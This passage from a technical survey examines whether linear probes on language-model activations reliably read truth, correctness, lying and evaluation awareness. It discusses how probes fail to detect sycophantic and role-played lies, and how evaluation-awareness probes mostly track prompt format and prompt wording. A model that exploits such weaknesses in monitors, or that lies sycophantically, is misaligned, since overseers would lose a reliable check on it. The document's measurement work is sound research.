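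θ = 2(t_G + t_P)

A negated statement has p = −1, so its activation differs from its average by τ(t_G − t_P). Its reading, relative to the average, is

θ·τ(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

How the probe scores negated statements depends on which vector is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe scores true negated statements above false ones, but by a smaller gap than for affirmative statements. If the two are equally long, it doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher, which would explain why accuracy on negated statements can fall well below 50%. If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the formula gives a true negated statement a reading of −6, the same as the true but rare statement in the earlier example of a confounded probe.

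If a share q of the training statements is negated, the average of p is 1 − 2q and the direction becomes

θ = 2[t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P]

When half the statements are negated, q is ½, so 1 − 2q is zero and t_P drops out. In Levinstein and Herrmann's retraining, the 550 negated company statements were only about 3% of more than 16,000, so 1 − 2q was still about 0.93. The formula applies only loosely to their probes, which were neural networks, but it suggests that the improvement was modest because there were too few negated examples.

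The equation can fit any pair of directions, so by itself it isn't evidence for a general truth direction. Given any direction d_A for affirmative statements and any direction d_N for negated ones, one can always set t_G = (d_A + d_N)/2 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/2, even if d_A and d_N are unrelated. The account becomes testable if the same t_G and t_P have to fit topics and types of statement that weren't used to find them.

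Bürger and colleagues ran such tests, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They estimated both directions from five topics and applied them to a sixth. Both were accurate for affirmative statements. The general direction was also accurate for negated statements, but the polarity-sensitive one was almost always wrong for them. Two directions captured more than 60% of the truth-related variation across topics, and adding statements with "and" and "or" revealed no important third direction. True and false number comparisons separated only along the general direction, presumably because the model doesn't represent "smaller than" as a negation.

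Finding the right threshold is a separate problem. In the first test, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average, which isn't possible for a single new statement of unknown type. Their full method adds a direction for polarity and adjusts for statement length. It classified 94% of statements on new topics correctly, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same balanced data and better than the label-free method CCS (82%). It reached 75% on "and" and "or" statements, which were absent from its training data, compared with 70% for each of the other two methods. It also did well on a small set of role-played lies.

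When Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, so those directions don't contain everything that correlates with truth. Each topic seems to have its own features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on one topic will use them.

### Predicting a model's own mistakes

A single truth direction looks more doubtful when the labels come from a model's own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave ten sets of questions to versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, let the models answer freely, and labelled each answer as right or wrong. Their probes read the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes trained and tested on the same task worked well, with an AUROC of 0.85 for trivia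 questions and 0.92 for maths in the instruction-tuned Mistral.

Most probes also scored above 0.5 on other tasks, but this is weak evidence of transfer because no probe could score below 0.5. Orgad and colleagues used the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC so that a reversed signal would also count. A better comparison is with a baseline that uses only the answer's logits, which the transferred probes rarely beat. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness instead of a universal one.

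Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred between three sets of factual questions but mostly not to or from biology and maths. They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes, but above 0.7 between the probes for two of the factual sets. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

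More varied training didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and a more complex probe, which routes each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better. These failures also make thresholds unreliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task to pass as correct, but with ordinary probes 34% passed on average, and far more on some tasks. A more cautious calibration method cut the average to 9%, but the share of correct answers recognised also fell, from 52% to 24%.

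*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared correctness directions from school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Across five models, no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

These studies measure something different from the studies on simple statements. Marks and Tegmark excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. Unlike a belief probe, a correctness probe has to classify a model's confident mistakes as wrong. To do so, it may rely on signs that the question is hard or that the model is guessing, and those signs may well differ between trivia and algebra. Poor transfer between correctness probes is therefore weaker evidence against a general truth direction for statements whose truth the model can judge.

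### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right. They propose that a model's activations contain some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in several and some that track it in only one. To test this, they assembled statements of five types.

| Type | True | False |
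|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles | A triangle has four sides and four angles |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

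The 4,000 ethical examples were adapted from an existing dataset. Each other type has about 1,200 examples, written by Gemini 3 Pro and filtered by the researchers. The false versions variously use "not", wrong quantities or wrong names, so that no single kind of change identifies them all.

Ying and colleagues added two datasets meant to capture lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the expert preferred the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. In that role, a true statement goes against what the user expects, so they counted it as the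 lie.

The main results are for logistic regression probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Other kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types of truth | about 0.28 |
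| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

Truth probes transferred well among the five types of truth but could not detect either kind of lying. The probes transferred to some existing tests of deception but not others.

But a low score on expectation-inverted lying doesn't necessarily mean that a probe failed to read the concept it was meant to read, because the dataset deliberately separates truth from honesty. Its labels are the opposite of factual truth, so a probe that read only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that read only compliance with the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. A score of about 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that the instruction to pretend changes the readings.

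The sycophancy labels are correct only if the model still believes its first answer after an expert has disagreed. It may instead have changed its mind, in which case the new answer isn't a lie. Ying and colleagues found that the model switched more often when it had been less confident, which is consistent with both explanations. The dataset also has a confound, because the user's preferred answer conflicts with the model's original one in every lie and agrees with it in every honest case. A probe trained on these examples could score well by detecting whether the user seems mistaken.

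The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to weaken this transfer. Probes trained on types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison doesn't test whether it does. In Qwen models, they found the change only when they restricted the size of the probes' weights more strongly.

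### When directions look unrelated

Cosine similarity can make two probes look unrelated even if they give similar readings. Ying and colleagues point out that their activations have 8,192 numbers but vary along fewer than 200 directions to any important extent. Two probes may differ mainly along the remaining directions, where activations hardly vary and the difference has no effect on the readings. They therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

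similarity(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv))

Here w and v are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose w = (1, 5) and v = (1, −5), and activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so the probes seem nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis version is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995, because almost all the variance is along the first coordinate, where the two probes have the same weight.

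The Mahalanobis version predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The strong fit is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, since wᵀΣv is the covariance of w·x and v·x. If one probe separates the classes in the test data well and the other's readings correlate with it, the other will usually separate them well too. Fitting the second probe also requires labelled data from the new domain, so the measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

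It still weakens the geometric evidence for separate notions of truth. Azizian and colleagues and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* both rely on ordinary cosine similarity, which is a poor measure of how much the readings agree. Azizian and colleagues also measured failed transfers directly, and those results don't depend on cosine similarity.

### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

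A general truth direction can exist even if probes trained on single tasks fail to transfer to other tasks. Suppose truth shifts the activations for task k by τ(g + s_k), where all tasks share the direction g and s_k is specific to task k. Let g have length 1 and each s_k length 3, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. Let the activations also have noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A difference-of-means probe for task k then lies along g + s_k, and the cosine similarity between two such probes is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

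If the true and false readings are D standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on one task separates true from false readings on another by D = 2/√10 = 0.63, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A probe along g would reach 0.92 on every task. The single-task probe does not point along g because the task-specific direction separates its training data much better. The next table compares this case with one in which tasks have nothing in common.

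| Training and test | Shared and specific directions | Specific directions only |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One task, tested on another | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Five tasks, tested on one of them | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Four tasks, tested on a fifth | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Failed transfer between single tasks therefore doesn't rule out a general direction. But success after training on all tasks together doesn't establish one either, because a probe can add up five unrelated directions and still sort each task well. Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe shows that one direction can separate true from false in every domain they tested. They take this as confirmation that general directions exist, but acknowledge that such a direction might be a sum of domain-specific ones, so the result doesn't show that the model has a single feature for truth.

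The same ambiguity affects an argument on the other side. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all tasks together worked about as well as adding up the separately trained probes, and took this as evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal. But in the example, adding up the probes works whether or not there is a shared direction. Azizian and colleagues also found that no combination of six tasks' directions matched a probe trained on the seventh. This shows that the seventh task has something specific to it, but it could also share something with the others.

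Testing on a task left out of training is more informative, since only a shared direction would help there. Azizian and colleagues found drops in this test, which suggests that what correctness probes share across the seven tasks is weak compared with what is specific to each. Seven tasks may also be too few. In the example, training on 40 other tasks instead of four would raise AUROC on a new task from 0.78 to 0.90, because the task-specific parts average out. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on single datasets lost about 25 points of accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

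Removing directions one at a time gives more direct evidence that they differ in how widely they apply. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, then trained another and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few, each at right angles to the earlier ones, also did well. So a probe doesn't need one particular general direction to sort every domain. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked well in one domain but were close to chance in the rest.

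Ying and colleagues also erased everything that linearly predicts one type of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked within their own domains, so those domains didn't depend entirely on the erased information. The probes transferred to some other domains but failed on others where they had worked before. This pattern doesn't fit a single direction shared by all domains or a wholly separate direction for each. In a model they fitted to the results, most of the information lay in directions shared by three to six domains.

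### Steering with general and specific directions

A direction that sorts every domain may still have little influence on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, so the ratio fell by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

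The effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The comparison also favours the specific directions, because many of them came from datasets about facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

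Marks and Tegmark's interventions were far more effective, and they took their directions from a different topic than the one they tested. But their model only had to label a statement in the prompt as TRUE or FALSE, while the model in the newer experiment had to favour the right answer to a question. A direction could affect how a model judges a given claim without affecting which claim it produces. Applying the same general and specific directions to both tasks, and to questions from several domains, would show whether the change of task explains the difference in results.

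## Does a reading survive a change of wording, prompt or task difficulty?

Typos, unusual word order and translation make it harder for a probe to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, even when the probe was trained on the altered text. Truth probes also do much worse when checking a claim requires counting or several calculations rather than recall. In small open models, an evaluation-awareness probe's score can depend far more on the prompts used to build the probe than on the model.

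### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed how true and false statements were written by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and reordering the words to imitate Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's true-or-false claims and from three sets of questions with candidate answers: MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions). They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

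Levinstein and Herrmann applied frozen probes to negated statements. Haller and colleagues instead trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, so a lower AUROC in their results means that true and false statements are harder to separate at that layer.

To compare the alterations on one scale, they measured how unexpected each version was to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

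where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means that AUROC falls as the text becomes more unusual.

On the original statements, neural-network probes in Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. The table gives the slopes for five of the ten models.

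| Model | True-or-false claims | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

AUROC fell in nearly every case, but the slopes don't show how far. Although Haller and colleagues call them standardised, some are below −1, which would be impossible if both variables had been standardised, because the slope would then be a correlation. The steep slopes of the 70-billion-parameter model are also hard to interpret. If a larger model assigns lower perplexity to all versions of a text, the same loss of AUROC is spread over a smaller range of perplexity, which makes the line steeper.

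The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as for all MMLU questions, so it isn't limited to facts the model lacks. Translation lowered AUROC substantially without raising perplexity, while negation had no effect on the retrained probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures on negation came from the earlier probes, not from the model's representations.

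The other declines may overstate how much information disappears. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would have missed information that became readable at a different layer. A typo can also fall in the name a claim is about, which makes the claim itself harder to judge. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are artificial and that natural paraphrases are hard to produce automatically.

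Two other studies tested paraphrases with directions fitted on the original wording, and their results seem to conflict. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that an honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in five models, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. The drop occurred whether the question was paraphrased by replacing words, restructuring it, or translating it into another language and back. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a correctness probe lost only 7.2% when tested on paraphrased answers to new questions. But those paraphrases only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the original answer, which made the test much easier.

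### Claims that take more steps to check

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) kept the subject matter fixed and varied how much work it takes to check a claim. Its nine datasets have 1,000 to 2,000 statements each.

| Task | Example | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Boston is in the United States | One fact |
| F1 | Boston is not in Australia | One fact and a negation |
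| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Two facts |
| F3 | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | A count over two cities |
| F4 | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Rome, Berlin, Oslo | A count over five cities |
| F5 | The same with two countries at once | Two counts over six cities |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations |
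| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations |

Logistic regression probes were fitted at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When trained and tested on the same task, the probes were almost perfect on F0 to F3 but reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 on F4. In tests with lists of different lengths, performance dropped at three cities and declined little further at four or five. With two cities, the model may be able to avoid counting by checking each one separately, as it would for a claim with "and".

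Probes did even worse when transferred to other tasks. One trained on F3 scored about 0.6 on F4, and one trained on A2 scored about 0.65 on A3. Probes trained on single facts worked on negations and "and" statements but not on counting. Probes also transferred poorly to the harder factual tasks in Llama 3.2 3B and in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

These failures have a different explanation from the ones caused by typos. The probe reads the last token of the statement, before the model can write out any steps. If a small model can't count the German cities by then, it has no belief about the total for the probe to read, and a good belief probe should produce a low AUROC. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the models' own accuracy to future work, so their results show where truth labels stop being linearly readable, but not whether the model had judged the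 claims correctly.

The choice of layer affects probe readings even for simple facts. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on F0 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, they classified negated statements well. Poulis and colleagues explain this with the two directions described by Bürger and colleagues, one general and one polarity-sensitive. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about 33%, and after that the general direction dominates. The two directions may therefore be equally important only at one stage of the model's processing.

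Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for a judgement, with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to these prompts in many layers, and had low cosine similarity with probes trained on the prompts. But differently worded requests for a judgement gave similar directions, so whether the prompt asked for a judgement mattered more than how it asked.

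In Llama 3.1 8B, the question also made arithmetic probes work almost perfectly on simple facts. The model may be computing the same kind of answer in both cases. The extra tokens don't explain the change, because putting random words of the same length before the statement gave much the same results as the bare statement. A neutral instruction to read the sentence changed the directions but didn't improve transfer in the same way. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks classify simple facts.

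### Thirty-six ways to build one probe

To build an evaluation-awareness probe, researchers usually take the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The wording of these prompts can affect the result. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probes built from six sets of training examples had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 for the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark.

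Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied the wording by writing six evaluation framings, such as a benchmark or a session under human oversight, and six deployment framings, such as a private chat or a request from a live application. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 prompt pairs. Both framings in a pair surrounded the same task text, so any difference between their average activations came from the framing.

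Noël tested each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. The score was the one used in earlier work:

score = the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

The score is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for perfect sorting, and a probe that sorts backwards scores the same as one that sorts correctly. The next table gives the scores of four Qwen 2.5 models for three prompt pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

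| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who tried only the first pair would have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who tried only the third would have concluded the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

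Correlations over four models can easily be noise, and Noël calculates that random slopes would often produce a similar mix of signs. But when Noël repeated the analysis on each half of the test prompts, the slopes for the 36 prompt pairs in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples. So the differences between prompt pairs aren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. Both halves used the same four models, though, so this doesn't show that other models of the same sizes would give the same slopes. Noël also found correlations of both signs in six sizes of Qwen3 (−0.62 to +1.00) and four sizes of OLMo 2 (−0.84 to +1.00).

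The directions also varied with the prompt pair. Two directions from the same prompt pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different prompt pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all prompt pairs. Directions with a low cosine similarity can still give similar readings, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes, but here the scores changed as well.

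One objection is that the framings don't all express the same concept. The private-chat framing states that nobody is recording the conversation, so contrasting it with human oversight may give a direction for being watched. The agent framing is less about privacy and more about being in the middle of a job. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measurement with language models, points out that a paraphrase that changes what is being measured is a different instrument. Some of the variation may therefore come from measuring different things. That would still be a problem when comparing models, because the published scores are all called evaluation awareness.

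### Why more test items do not help

Noël used generalizability theory to measure the problem. The theory is a way to estimate how far a score would hold under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one prompt pair and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.12 and 0.18. Which model ranks higher depends on the prompt pair. Testing ten times as many items with the first pair would only measure 0.20 and 0.12 more precisely. Using more prompt pairs would show that neither model scores higher in general.

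The generalizability coefficient expresses how reliably a design ranks models:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here k is the number of prompt pairs and n is the number of sets of test items. The variance σ²ₘ measures how much models differ on average, σ²ₘₚ how much those differences change from one prompt pair to another, and σ²ₘᵢ how much they change from one set of items to another. σ²ᵣ is the remaining variation. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking wouldn't depend on the prompts or items, and a coefficient near 0 means it depends almost entirely on them.

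As an example, let σ²ₘ be 1, σ²ₘₚ 40, σ²ₘᵢ 3 and σ²ᵣ 6.

| Prompt pairs (k) | Sets of items (n) | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 40 + 3 + 6) | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 40 + 0.03 + 0.06) | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 3 + 0.06) | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.03 + 0.0006) | 0.70 |

With a single prompt pair, using a hundred times as many items makes almost no difference, because adding items doesn't reduce the largest term. Adding prompt pairs does reduce it, and extra items become useful only after that.

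Differences between the four Qwen 2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one prompt pair, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs to 0.541. In a simpler check, the rankings of the four models hardly matched across the 36 prompt pairs, with a concordance of 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even with unlimited prompt pairs, reliability would therefore not reach 0.80, a common standard, unless researchers also used more items. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if models differed as much as published scores suggest, and ten for OLMo 2. A stricter calculation, which treats the two halves of each pair separately, requires 56 evaluation framings, while current studies typically use one.

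The 0.8% figure comes from four small models of one family and is the lowest that Noël found. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, which included models of up to 32 billion parameters and had a coefficient of 0.263. In all three families, the interaction between model and prompt was larger than the differences between models, but the size of the effect varied a lot.

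Technical details that papers rarely report also affected the results. Noël compared 12 versions of the procedure that all fit its published description but differed in which layers and tokens they included, whether they shortened long prompts, and how they encoded line breaks. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor. The format of the conversation matters too. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, GPT-OSS-20B's peak score was substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

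### Scores from a direction without content

A high score on these 400 prompts is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, because the prompts labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions and those labelled as deployment are real users' requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction related to a prompt's format or source will therefore score above chance.

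To find out how much, Noël adapted the idea of random labels to probes built from pairs of prompts. The published probes use questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, each with two opposite answers. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where n is now the number of questions and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The prompts and the procedure stay the same, but the direction no longer has a consistent meaning.

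Noël compared this control with the scores that Manek (2026) published for four Qwen 2.5 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Manek's code contained two prompt formats, with no record of which one had produced the results, so Noël tried both. On average, the meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control with the first format, and two other models' scores were with the second, but no model's score was that far above it with both. The 7-billion-parameter model's published score (0.190) was below the control's average with either format (0.220 and 0.203).

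Earlier controls looked more reassuring. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, random directions had an AUROC of only 0.517, compared with 0.816 for the chosen probe. But that study applied the random directions at the layer where the real probe did best. Noël's control, like the published scores, takes the best result across all layers and counts backwards sorting as success. Both choices raise the score of a meaningless direction. Still, an AUROC of 0.816 corresponds to a score of 0.316, above all of Noël's averages for the control. The 70-billion-parameter model may therefore carry a stronger signal than the small ones, although Noël didn't run the control on it.

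### Two studies of model size

Noël also reanalysed two studies with conflicting results on model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that scores rise with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It excludes Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, citing possible contamination of their training data with benchmarks. Manek included Qwen 2.5 and found no steady rise. The AUROC for Qwen 2.5 was 0.711 in the smallest model, 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased.

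The positive trend in the first study held after the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer inflates every score somewhat, but when Noël subtracted this effect, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël couldn't run the control with meaningless directions on these models.

Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones, was less reliable. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the layers in the median model and up to 83% in the least stable one. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data can change which layer scores highest. The best layer may still depend on model size, but this measurement is too unstable to establish that.

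Noël attributes the disagreement about the trend to the choice of prompts, because the correlations from the 36 prompt pairs span both published results. This shows that prompts could cause such a disagreement, but not that they did here. Both studies appear to have used the same 203 contrasting questions, introduced in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They differed in which models they tested, and possibly in the kind of technical details that mattered a lot in Noël's comparison.

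### Separating evaluation from its format

Noël's results are about the measurement and don't settle whether models represent being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* addresses that question more directly by varying a prompt's purpose separately from its format. It trained one probe in Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests. For a second probe, it added casual prompts from a dialogue test and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

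| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on it, so the multiple-choice layout and similar structure mattered more than style. The second probe's success shows that the activations contain information that separates the two purposes even when the format doesn't. But all the casual test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, so the second probe may have recognised that dataset rather than the prompts' purpose. Running it on casual test prompts from a source absent from its training data would show which it had recognised.

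Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, offer evidence of a more robust signal. They reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and found that a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts. They conclude that the representation doesn't depend on format. But word counts alone separate the original prompts almost perfectly, so the probe might rely on differences between the two sources that remain after rewording. Training a word-count classifier on the original prompts and testing it on the reworded ones would show how much of the probe's performance can be matched without the model's activations.

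Transfer to other benchmarks has been weak so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would produce a certain marker in its output. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One of them reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but all four were below chance (0.5) on real user conversations. The best of the ten probes had a median of 0.661.

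## Does a reading keep its meaning later in a conversation or after further training?

A probe reading often doesn't keep its meaning. The reading for the same claim can reverse during a conversation, rise when the model repeats a wrong answer, or become less accurate after further training. A belief probe should show some of these changes, because a model's beliefs can change. Other changes come from irrelevant text, a role the model is playing, or reading the wrong token.

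### Relevant and irrelevant premises

A belief should respond to relevant evidence and ignore other text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth probe readings behave this way by placing a premise before a hypothesis. In one example, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis is "In New York, days are shortest in December". They described the premise as correct in some prompts and as incorrect in others.

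Write p(h) for the probe's reading of the hypothesis alone, p(h; q⁺) for its reading after the affirmed premise, p(h; q⁻) after the denied premise and p(h; q′) after an unrelated one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

and the error scores express other changes as multiples of it:

E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Suppose the hypothesis alone gets a score of 0.60 and the affirmed premise raises the score to 0.80, so PE is 0.20. If a sentence about granite raises the score to 0.72 instead, E2 is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, although it should be 0. Another measure, E1, works like E2 but replaces the premise's letters with random characters.

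E3 and E4 correspond to two reasonable ways of treating a denied premise. A model that treats the text as true should find the hypothesis less likely after the denial, which makes E3 zero. A model that relies on its prior information about New York's winter should ignore whether the text affirms or denies the premise, which makes E4 zero. If the denied premise gives 0.65 in the example, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75, so the reading is closer to the first way. Both scores can be zero only if the premise has no effect.

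Schouten and colleagues computed these scores for versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives average readings in Llama 2 7B from a logistic regression probe trained on school science questions without premises.

| Relation of premise to hypothesis | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Contradicts it | 0.24 | 0.41 |

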